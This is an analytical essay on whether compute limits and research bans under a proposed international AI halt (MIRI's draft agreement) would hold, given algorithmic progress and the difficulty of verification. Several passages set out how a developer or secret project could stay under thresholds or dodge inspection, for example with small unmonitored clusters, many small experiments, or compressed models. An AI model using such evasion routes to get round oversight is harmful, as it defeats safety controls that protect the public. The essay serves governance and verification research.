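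There isn't much evidence about which assumption is closer to the truth. Economists usually measure something slightly different, how much efficiency improves when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Epoch AI reports that estimates are very uncertain but lie on both sides of 1, the value at which doubling all past research doubles efficiency. Ho thinks some of the estimates are too low because they assume only threefold progress a year, but that they may also be too high because they attribute gains from larger training runs to research.

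These estimates do suggest that both simple calculations are too pessimistic. They treat each new improvement as no harder to find than the last. If returns are close to 1, efficiency has been tripling each year only because the total stock of research has also been tripling, and a much smaller field couldn't keep that up. Allowing for this, the gain becomes:

gain = (1 + h × ln(r) × s^p × T)^(1/h)

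The new term, h, is how quickly improvements get harder to find, and it equals p divided by the measured returns. With returns of 1, research at a tenth of the effort for 20 years gives a gain of about 3 if progress is proportional to effort, and about 20 if it is proportional to the square root of effort. With returns of 3, the gain in the square-root case is about 100.

A gain of between 3 and 100 is therefore more plausible than 1,000 if people do the research and the ban removes 90% of the effort. But the estimates come from years when the field was growing quickly, and nobody has seen what happens when it shrinks that much. The researchers who remained might also be unusually good, especially if a government had recruited them for a secret project.

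These averages also leave out sudden jumps. In Ho and colleagues' 2024 study, the transformer's estimated gain is sevenfold, with a confidence interval of 3 to 46. One more discovery like the transformer could bring a larger gain than the 20-year total in the more optimistic calculations.

### Where the decline might stop

Algorithms can't improve forever. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) found that researchers improved a smaller share of algorithms across computer science in the decades after the 1970s, possibly because some had already reached the theoretical optimum. Mathematicians can prove the minimum number of steps needed for some problems, such as sorting a list by comparing its items, but nobody has a comparable proof for training an AI.

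The human brain gives a rough idea of how little computation human-level learning might need. Suppose the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second. Someone who grows up and trains for a profession over 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, has then used about 10^24 operations, which happens to equal MIRI's Strict Threshold. If a machine could learn as efficiently as a person, the threshold would already be high enough to allow human-level AI.

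The figure of 10^24 could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction, giving a range of 10^22 to 10^26, because scientists don't know how much of the brain's activity a computer would have to reproduce. The estimate also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years before any individual started learning. Engineers might need extra compute to make up for that. But they might also find methods better than the brain's, and a dangerous AI might not need everything a person learns, so 10^24 isn't a lower bound. Still, the estimate suggests that governments can't count on progress stopping before a dangerous model fits within the limit.

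Some evidence suggests that algorithmic progress would slow before the compute needed became very small. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2014 and 2023, but no gain that large appears directly in its data. The study also found no compelling evidence that modern methods would let an extremely small model match a much larger one. Matching a 5 × 10^26 FLOP model with 10^22 FLOP would take a 50,000-fold gain, more than twice the study's 22,000-fold estimate. This is a reason to doubt the later years of the schedules, but not a good reason to leave the limit where it is.

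### How extra inference weakens a limit on training

Models can make up for less training with more inference, as reasoning models do when they write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that developers can cut a model's inference compute tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much compute in training. If the tradeoff works equally well in reverse, a model trained at the limit of 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP by using ten times as much compute on each answer. To compensate, governments would have to lower the limit by a factor of 10 to 100, as much as they would to offset two to four years of threefold annual progress.

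Scher compared two of Alibaba's Qwen models, one released in 2024 and a reasoning model released seven and a half months later. The newer model scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, but it took more compute to run because its answers were much longer. Some of the apparent gain in training efficiency in Scher's estimate therefore comes from shifting computation from training to use.

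Scher doesn't think this matters much for catastrophic risk, because running a model usually costs much less than a malicious group could afford. He cites a study in which AI systems developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The reader who criticised his estimate replied that today's models are still far from catastrophically dangerous, and that the cost of running them does matter for the hardest tasks they can do. Scher's argument is more convincing for a task that needs doing only once, such as designing a weapon, than for running thousands of AI systems as researchers for months.

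Lowering the limit can compensate for better inference only in models that nobody has trained yet, not in the powerful models that people have already downloaded. Epoch AI lists gains of 5 to 30 times from individual improvements made after pre-training. Some of these improvements, such as better prompts and software tools, need little or no further training.

Barnett points out that if dangerous capabilities required a great deal of inference, people might need large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. This offers some protection, but sixteen unmonitored H100s can do a lot of inference. At half their peak speed, they could in theory produce about five billion tokens a day with a 70-billion-parameter model, although in practice they would spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. If inference algorithms also keep improving threefold a year, as *The Price of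 Progress* estimates, the same chips could do nine times as much useful work after two years. Officials testing a model to set the training limit would therefore have to give it far more time and computing power than ordinary users do, and allow for further improvements before the next review.

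## Whether algorithms can improve without large computers

The schedules in the last section assume that a compute limit doesn't affect the rate of algorithmic progress. But a limit might slow progress, because researchers test most of their ideas by training models. If it slowed progress enough, governments would need to lower the limit only occasionally and could leave research unrestricted.

### What past innovations cost to develop

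*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop the methods behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett reviewed the reports on these models and their predecessors and listed 36 innovations that the developers had used in pre-training. The list includes the transformer, methods for splitting text into pieces of words, and ways to divide a training run among many chips.

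For each innovation, Barnett found the original paper and estimated the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware. The researchers who invented the transformer, for example, trained all their models on one machine with eight P100s, an older Nvidia chip. Training them took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total. One H100 is more than ten times as fast as that whole machine and, at half its peak speed, could repeat every experiment in the paper in under a day.

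Barnett then looked at how many of the innovations would have fitted within different caps on total operations. His data give these results:

| Cap on total operations | Innovations within the cap |
|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 14 of 36 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 18 of 36 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 24 of 36 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 of 36 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 36 of 36 |

The result is similar for a cap on hardware, since about half of the innovations need no more than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He thinks the same is true of American export controls on chips, because rival countries already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

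This suggests that MIRI's draft limits would not restrain research by themselves. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, could perform 10^21 operations in about 17 hours. The draft's thresholds also apply to each training run separately, whereas Barnett adds up all the experiments in a paper, so researchers could stay below a threshold by running many small experiments.

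The original papers report the hardware used for only 23 of the innovations. Sixteen of these would have fitted on sixteen H100s. The other seven are ways of spreading a training run across many chips, and a secret project with only a few chips would have little use for most of them.

### What the count leaves out

Barnett counts only published experiments. Researchers also run many that fail, and other teams often test an idea on larger models before anyone relies on it, so the work used more compute than he estimates. It may still have needed less than he estimates, because researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to save compute. His list also leaves out post-training and any methods that companies have kept secret.

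Among algorithmic innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware used became about 2.1 times as fast each year. Computation per dollar rose only about 30% a year, so cheaper computing doesn't explain the whole increase. If these trends continued until 2028, the typical innovation would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress.

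The newest entries on his list fit this trend, as seven of the eight innovations from 2024 took more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP. None of the eight papers reports its hardware, so the finding about eight H100s comes entirely from work published in 2023 or earlier. Researchers may have used more compute only because they had more of it, and a cap would encourage them to run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner.

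The most serious weakness is that Barnett gives every innovation equal weight. If a few produced most of the gains, whether those few could have been developed under a cap matters much more than whether the rest could.

### Innovations that work better at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to measure how much compute individual innovations save. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its features with older equivalents and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same prediction error. Most features saved less than half the compute. Together, all the changes they tested, including the transformer itself, made training only 7.9 times as efficient as it was with an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced. Adding published estimates for other improvements, such as better data, brought the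 total gain to about 76-fold, far less than the 22,000-fold gain implied by Ho and colleagues' 2024 study.

To explain the difference, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. For both designs, the error fell with training compute, C, roughly as follows:

error above the minimum = a / C^b

As compute increased, the transformer's error fell faster than the LSTM's, so its advantage kept growing. The results imply that each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the advantage. The transformer is an example of a scale-dependent innovation, a method whose benefit appears or grows only in large training runs.

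The other scale-dependent innovation was the better balance between model size and training data. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical training budget for a notable model in 2023, the estimated gains were:

| Innovation | Gain in efficiency since 2012 | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
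| Total | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

The two scale-dependent innovations account for 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. At 10^16 FLOP, by contrast, all the innovations together might give only a twentyfold gain.

The estimate for the transformer is extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters, and a small error in b would change it a lot. Few people have studied how best to scale an LSTM, so better settings might also narrow the gap. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate, and better data could explain part of the difference. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a comparison of public models and datasets from 2019 to 2025. On a naive reading, most of the progress up to 2024 came from better data, and much less came from model design.

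Josephson's group reached a similar conclusion about scale in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). In their tests, three innovations that work at any size made a small version of GPT-2 about 3.5 times as efficient to train. They estimate from published work that innovations requiring large models can give gains of 10- to 50-fold or more. They tested only one model size, so they relied partly on other people's results to decide which innovations depend on scale.

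These results suggest that a halt would slow measured algorithmic progress even if research continued freely. The training compute of notable models has grown about fourfold a year, and some of the apparent progress came from using the same methods in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if this trend continued, a modern transformer's advantage over an LSTM would keep growing by about 63% a year even if nobody improved the transformer. That growth would stop if training runs stopped getting larger.

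But a new scale-dependent innovation would still help any training run that remained legal. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is about 77 times the compute at which the transformer gives an estimated 352-fold gain. Lowering the limit a hundredfold would reduce the benefit of a similar innovation only about fivefold.

### Finding an idea and proving it

Barnett's finding that innovation is cheap and Gundlach's finding that the biggest gains depend on scale can both be true, because researchers may discover an idea on a small machine and need a large one to confirm how much it is worth. The two most important innovations in Gundlach's study show that this varies a lot:

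| Innovation | Compute used to develop it | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | 352-fold |
| Better balance of model size and data | 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.7-fold |

The transformer gave a far larger gain, although its inventors used about 2,600 times less compute. Even in Gundlach's smallest comparison, which used only as much training compute as one H100 could perform in a second or two, a modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. A compute cap that kept researchers from seeing such an advantage would have to cover ordinary computers.

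In 2020, researchers at OpenAI mistakenly recommended putting most extra compute into larger models rather than more data, partly because they had studied models that were too small. DeepMind corrected this in 2022 by training much larger models. A strict compute cap might have delayed that correction.

Some useful ideas barely help small models. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a way to save memory that researchers introduced in 2019. They tested it mainly on models that already had enough memory, and its value became clear only as models grew.

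*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites two senior Google engineers, Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, who say that many ideas do well in small experiments and then fail in larger ones. Researchers under a cap could therefore collect promising ideas without knowing which ones would work at a larger scale. Scher thinks nobody could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s, but larger experiments would be easier to detect. A compute cap is therefore better at slowing the testing of ideas than at preventing their discovery.

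How much a halt slows the testing of new algorithms depends on how many chips researchers keep. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s at half speed could repeat the experiments behind DeepMind's correction in about two and a half days. A company with 100,000 H100s in a declared data centre could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP roughly every seven hours, so a legal limit on the size of each run would still leave it enough chips for more than a thousand such tests a year. MIRI's draft would prevent this mainly by requiring approval for each run and allowing only listed techniques, both of which restrict research as well as compute. Removing the chips, as the hardwired pause would, could slow research without a list of permitted techniques.

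DeepSeek's work shows that researchers can do a lot with limited hardware, although a halt would impose tighter limits. The final training of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million for a similar Llama model on better chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), the paper behind Josephson's article, notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. Even if the figures are right, DeepSeek used well over 10^23 FLOP to develop each of its two main changes to the transformer, according to Barnett's estimates.

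### Whether more researchers can make up for fewer chips

Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity between researchers and compute is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, research needs both, and a fixed supply of chips caps its speed. Most of the work on this comes from a debate about whether AI systems that do AI research could cause an explosion in capabilities without new chips.

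*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to researchers' wages, the companies used more of it per employee. The size of this response implies an elasticity of 2.58, which means extra researchers could replace a lot of compute.

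They then assumed instead that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Such experiments become more expensive as models grow. This assumption gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

Neither estimate is reliable. The data cover only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. The error wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu helped to write, calls their findings inconclusive. It cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training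 runs only 10%. That ratio is very different from the one Whitfill and Wu assumed, and it suggests that OpenAI found experiments well worth the compute.

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that compute is a fairly weak constraint. His best guess corresponds to an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. At 0.83, an unlimited number of AI researchers could speed up progress about 32-fold with today's chips. Studies of other industries tend to find lower values. At 0.71, near one estimate for American manufacturing, the maximum speed-up would be about sixfold, which Davidson considers implausibly low. He argues that AI researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and improve every part of the training process. He doubts that a factory has comparable options.

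Davidson also points out that better algorithms make experiments need less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. To the objection that only near-frontier experiments count, he replies that the world has become able to run fewer of these over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet progress didn't slow down. Josephson grants the point but replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, which may be enough to reveal most scale-dependent gains.

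A halt would change the inputs in the opposite direction, leaving the researchers and taking away their compute. Using Davidson's formula, and his assumption that the two inputs start out equally important, the research effort that remains is:

effort = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

K is the share of research compute that remains, and L is the share of researchers. If all the researchers stay, L is 1:

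| Elasticity | Effort left after losing 90% of compute | Effort left after losing 99% of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu, first estimate) | 46% | 35% |
| 1 (top of Davidson's range) | 32% | 10% |
| 0.83 (bottom of Davidson's range) | 28% | 6% |
| 0 (Whitfill and Wu, second estimate) | 10% | 1% |

If training efficiency tripled each year before the halt, and progress is proportional to effort, then 6% of the effort would make training about four times as efficient over 20 years, and 35% would make it more than 2,000 times as efficient. Whether a government that removed 99% of the chips would also need to restrict research could therefore depend on the elasticity. The formula is least reliable for changes this large, because economists usually estimate elasticities from much smaller ones.

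The bottom row probably exaggerates how much a halt would slow research. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, the number of useful experiments depends on research compute divided by the size of the largest training run. If governments reduced both by 99%, researchers could run as many experiments near the new limit as they could near the old one. The results would apply to smaller models, but those are the models that a developer evading the limit would want to train.

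Ho and Whitfill think the whole debate rests on unreliable data and that experiments are the best way to improve that data. According to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, one of their suggestions is to give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare their progress. This would directly test how much a compute cap slows research, and AI companies could run the experiment before any halt.

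### Approaches that might need little compute

All this evidence comes from deep learning. There is very little evidence about whether a different approach would need much less compute. Scher and colleagues expect that it would, while Barnett calls the possibility speculative in *The Closing Window*. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own AI company, expects a new "age of research" from about 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). His prediction is about the importance of new ideas and doesn't imply that they will work on small computers.

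A model that learns from far less data would be one sign that algorithms can improve without large computers. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, thinks it is unclear whether models have become much better at this over the last few years, because developers have mostly given them more and better data. A halt might itself encourage researchers to look for such improvements. Barnett suggests that researchers who can't get large computers may turn to methods that take few resources to develop and are most useful for small AI systems, which are the hardest for a compute limit to control.

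### When AI systems do the research

If AI systems take over research, the researchers will be programs that also need chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the labour available for research becomes:

research labour = human researchers + (algorithmic efficiency × inference compute) / compute needed per AI researcher

Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI systems that do research, and these systems may find still better algorithms. This could happen without any new training chips.

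Whether the process speeds up or fades away depends on how strongly each improvement contributes to the next. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and colleagues multiply three effects:

strength = (algorithmic gain from more research) × (research gain from more capable AI) × (capability gain from better algorithms)

Each effect is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If the product of these effects is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. If it is below 1, AI still helps, but the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than AI's ability to find them.

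Using Epoch AI's index of model capability, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% since companies released coding agents, AI systems that write and run software by themselves. At that rate, a ten-point gain would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with the fourfold increase needed. They add that the effect has been growing recently, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

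The 9% figure relies on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work, so any exaggeration in those reports would make it too high. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish more direct evidence, such as the share of technical advances that AI produces. Google DeepMind, for example, reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve agent had found improvements that cut the training time of a language model by 1%. In June 2026, Scher wrote that leading AI companies were trying to automate their researchers' work but that people remained important. He expects AI to do substantially more of this work within several years, and thinks it may be doing much or even all of the research by the time an agreement takes effect.

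Automation could also produce a burst of progress that soon runs out. AI systems are probably most useful for problems where they can easily check the answer, such as making a calculation run faster. Suppose half the compute used in training goes to calculations that AI can improve and half to a part that it can't. If the first half needed only a tenth of the compute, training would be only 1.8 times as efficient overall. If it needed none, efficiency would only double.

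Davidson estimates a 10 to 40% chance of a much larger jump, a gain of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute within a year without new hardware. If all of it came from more efficient training, developers could match a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP using only 5 × 10^21 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could perform in less than four days. But his estimate is for research with today's supply of chips, and a secret project during a halt would have far fewer, both for its experiments and for running its AI researchers.

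## Which research would be banned and which allowed

MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, also restricts research directly, because researchers could keep improving algorithms with fairly few chips. Article VIII sets out which kinds of research are restricted.

### What Article VIII restricts

The article names four categories of restricted research:

1. Better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would "significantly" increase its capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computational resources needed to develop it.
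2. Distributed training methods that would weaken monitoring by letting developers work outside inspected facilities, and methods designed to evade the compute thresholds.
3. Advances in the manufacture of AI chips or their components.
4. Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Scher and colleagues include manufacturing because a new way of making chips could produce ones that nobody tracks. They include chip design because efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a data centre easier to hide. Neither category has a qualifier such as "dramatically", so research into small improvements might be restricted too. Some of the same factory processes also make smartphone chips, so the restrictions could slow progress in those chips. They could also obstruct the hardwired pause, since an inference-only chip is a new and more efficient AI chip.

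A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would classify restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research and let the division review it, but would have to prevent prohibited research. The draft doesn't assign any of the four categories to either group, so a researcher couldn't tell whether a project in one of them would be prohibited or only monitored.

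Governments also couldn't fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research, or supply chips for it. The list is long because a company in one country might hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and Scher and colleagues want each government to be responsible for its part. The scope of the teaching ban is unclear. Lecturers could presumably still explain the transformer, but the draft has no explicit exception for methods already public.

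The exemption for research on specific applications covers medicine, climate modelling, materials science and robots for particular tasks. It also covers "scientific discovery", a much broader term that could describe an AI system that does research in many fields.

As with the compute limits, the division could redraw any of these boundaries, and the Director-General could make an urgent change for thirty days. But a veto would do more lasting damage here, because researchers could publish a method the day after an emergency ban on it lapsed, and no later ban could take it back. Article VIII refers to the procedure for ordinary changes, but that procedure doesn't list Article VIII among the articles it covers. This looks like a drafting mistake, since MIRI's treaty for the book includes it.

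### Five papers that test the boundary

Scher and colleagues don't apply the article to particular papers. The five papers below are already public, so the question is how officials would have classified them when they were new.

Language models use attention to compare each word-piece with the ones before it. The standard method stored a large table of these comparisons in the chip's main memory and then read it back. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that works through the table in blocks small enough to fit in the chip's small, fast internal memory. The method gives the same result and trained the language model GPT-2 up to three times as fast as a common implementation. It takes slightly more arithmetic, because the chip recalculates some results instead of storing them, so it wouldn't help a developer stay below a limit counted in FLOP. But it would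 reduce the chips or time needed.

Whether Article VIII covers FlashAttention depends on what "computational resources" means. If the term includes chips and time, a threefold gain is probably large enough to restrict. But the danger from this kind of improvement is limited, because Scher and colleagues already assume that unmonitored chips run at half their peak speed. Software that only keeps the chips busier could at most cut the time sixteen H100s need for 10^24 FLOP from two years to one. Officials could reasonably classify such work as controlled rather than prohibited.

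Compression is harder to classify. In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) stored each parameter of a 175-billion-parameter model in three or four bits instead of sixteen, with little loss of accuracy. This makes a model cheaper to run but no more capable. The first category covers only training methods, so Article VIII would probably allow the work. But Scher and colleagues write in their notes that the ban would also need to cover advances in inference algorithms. The largest unmonitored cluster has enough memory for about 640 billion parameters at sixteen bits each, or 2.6 trillion at four bits, so better compression would let people run much larger models without inspection. MIRI's treaty for the book would probably restrict the work, because it also covers the efficiency of using AI.

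An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2019) changed how a popular optimizer keeps parameters from growing too large, and tested the new version, AdamW, on image classification. Google DeepMind later used AdamW to train GraphCast, a weather model, and Meta used it to train Llama 3. If weather scientists invented a better optimizer during a halt, the exemption would protect them only if the optimizer didn't advance general capabilities. Someone would have to try it on a language model to find out, and that test might itself be restricted research.

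Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, often to make it safer. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) described parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word-piece and predict that whatever followed it then will come next. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues used a test based on this behaviour to find weaknesses in an alternative to attention, then designed a better version. When combined with a little attention, this version predicted text slightly better than a comparable transformer.

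Article VIII would probably allow the first of these papers and might restrict the second, but by then the useful insight would already be public. Scher and colleagues would let officials exempt safety evaluations from the training limits, but Article VIII has no similar exemption for safety research. MIRI's treaty for the book invites governments to help fund interpretability research.

The medical example is the easiest to classify. *U-Net* (Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, 2015) introduced a network that outlines cells and other structures in microscope images. Article VIII would allow this work as an application. Developers later adapted the design for general image generators such as Stable Diffusion, but these are still far from superintelligence, so the exemption is probably right. A medical model that learned from very few scans would be harder to classify if its method also worked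 for language.

### Three ways to draw the line

Officials could classify research by its purpose or by its effect on efficiency, or they could allow only listed techniques. Article VIII combines the first two approaches, and the AI Technique Whitelist is an example of the third. The table shows how officials would probably treat the five papers if they used each approach alone.

| Paper | By purpose | By effect on efficiency | By permitted techniques |
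|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | Restricted | Restricted | Approval needed in large training runs |
| GPTQ | Allowed | Restricted if running costs count | Allowed |
| AdamW | Allowed | Restricted if the gain is large enough | Approval needed in large training runs |
| Induction heads | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| U-Net | Allowed | Allowed unless it helps general models | Approval needed in large training runs |

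A rule based on purpose is the easiest for most scientists to follow, since they know what they are working on. It protects medicine and weather forecasting, but also allows general methods that people discover in those fields. A company could describe research on a general model as drug discovery, and officials would have to prove otherwise. The rule could also catch someone who wants to make a general model use less electricity. The draft avoids arguments about intent in one situation, by having officials assume that developers who break the training limits without authorisation were trying to build superintelligence.

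A rule based on efficiency would address the danger more directly, because more efficient methods weaken the compute limit whatever their inventors intended. But it would also cover a lot of harmless work, since nearly everyone who uses AI wants it to be cheaper. It could also miss scale-dependent innovations, whose benefit barely shows in small experiments. And if officials judged each paper separately, they would miss the combined effect of small gains. For example, six improvements of 20% each make training about three times as efficient. Officials could lower the threshold, but they would then have to review far more papers.

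With the whitelist, nobody has to predict what a new method will do. But it applies only to runs above 10^22 FLOP, so people could still invent techniques on paper and test them in smaller runs. In larger runs, the whitelist would delay new techniques even for medical models, unless officials had exempted them.

The list's effect depends on how precisely officials write it. If an entry permits "filtering training data", developers could use better filters every year without adding a technique to the list. This would be a serious gap if, as Ho suspects, most algorithmic progress comes from data. If the entry names one particular filter, developers would need approval for every change to it.

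For declared training, the whitelist is the most workable of the three rules, but it would not stop a secret project from using published methods. To prevent publication, officials would still have to judge the effects of research, and they would make most of their mistakes in those judgements.

### How a similar line has worked in biology

The United States has tried to define dangerous research on viruses and other biological agents for more than twenty years. A 2024 policy included work that alters the range of hosts a pathogen can infect. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop about the policy with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. One participant said people at their university did this kind of work with common laboratory organisms "all the time". Others didn't know how to interpret words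 such as "directly", "reasonably" and "highly". The words "significantly" and "dramatically" in Article VIII would probably be hard to interpret too.

The participants supported the policy's goals but wanted real cases that showed where the line was. One said that people need a list of dangerous agents for guidance, but may then assume that anything missing from it is safe. A list of AI techniques would present the same dilemma. The organisers had invited the participants, many of whom administered such rules, so their views may not represent scientists in general. But they would have had to explain the policy to scientists.

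The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Trump withdrew it that month and ordered a replacement, but Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without one. Meanwhile, the government suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Critics objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

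The replacement came out in July 2026. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments that have a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes are:

- making a biological agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it;
- making it resist treatment or avoid detection;
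- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making a host population more susceptible to it;
- creating or recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

An experiment that only might produce one of these outcomes must be reviewed by an independent body before the government can fund it. This resembles the controlled category in Article VIII, but the biology policy includes a test for which experiments need review. They need it if relevant experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", but not if those experts consider it possible but highly unlikely.

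The government presents this as a shift from lists to an assessment of risk. ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness agency, calls the result a "single, clear standard" in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Many scientists disagree. Even some who want tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will complicate the rules, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, told reporters that the policy could be too lenient or too strict, according to Huxiu. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

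Supporters of the policy favour leaving room for judgement. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes case-by-case review because no list can cover everything biologists might do. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies define objective criteria for the decisions. Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance to research institutions.

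Officials reviewing AI research would have a harder task than those reviewing biology in one respect. A biologist usually proposes to change a particular organism, and other experts can estimate what the change will do. An optimizer can be used to train almost any model, and its full effect may appear only in training runs that the agreement forbids.

The biology policy also exempts purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. Scientists may design a dangerous organism on a computer, but the funding ban applies when they propose to make it. The closest equivalent in AI would be to let researchers study new methods but require approval before anyone uses them in a large training run, which is how the whitelist works. However, a biologist still needs a laboratory to make the organism, while a developer with a good enough algorithm might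 need only a few unmonitored chips.

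## Whether a research ban could be verified

If governments agreed to ban some AI research, the United States and China would each want evidence that the other had stopped doing it. Verification means gathering enough evidence for each side to be justifiably confident that the other is keeping the rules. To verify a compute limit, inspectors can count chips and measure how heavily they are used. Inspectors would have much less to look at under a research ban, because research consists largely of people thinking and writing code, and the experiments need relatively few chips.

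In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher uses MIRI's draft agreement as a framework but leaves open which research the agreement should prohibit.

### Who might break the ban

Scher considers three kinds of violator:

- A government might run a secret project, as the United States did when it built the first atomic bomb. The project would have strong security and possibly hidden data centres.
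- A well-known AI company, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, might continue its research. These companies have the skills and chips to make rapid progress, but they generally obey the law.
- Isolated academics or small groups might carry on because they believe in the work. Scher expects them to progress slowly, if at all, unless they find a completely new approach to AI.

Inspectors know where to find a company and only have to check what it is doing. With a secret project or an isolated researcher, they first have to discover that the work exists.

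### How many people matter

A ban is easier to verify if few people are able to break it. In their notes on Article IX of the draft, which deals with verifying the research restrictions, Scher and colleagues give these rough figures:

| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
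| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

The second row is based on a count of 2,708 contributors credited across six models, with an allowance for companies such as Anthropic that publish no such list. The first row is less certain because it relies on common opinion and a remark by the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing power to build a frontier model.

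Scher's later paper treats tens of thousands as a reasonable overall figure, which is few enough for regular interviews. An interviewer who saw four researchers a week could see about 180 a year, so 170 interviewers could see 30,000. But a new approach to AI might come from someone in the last row of the table, and no government could keep track of all those people. A list of researchers would also go out of date during a halt lasting decades, as the people on it retired and younger people learned the field from papers that are already public.

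### What Article IX requires

In each country, a domestic agency would stay in contact with researchers working close to the boundary of the ban, so that they knew the rules, and would penalise people who broke them. It would also run a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries, since a scientist doing permitted work might come across a prohibited method.

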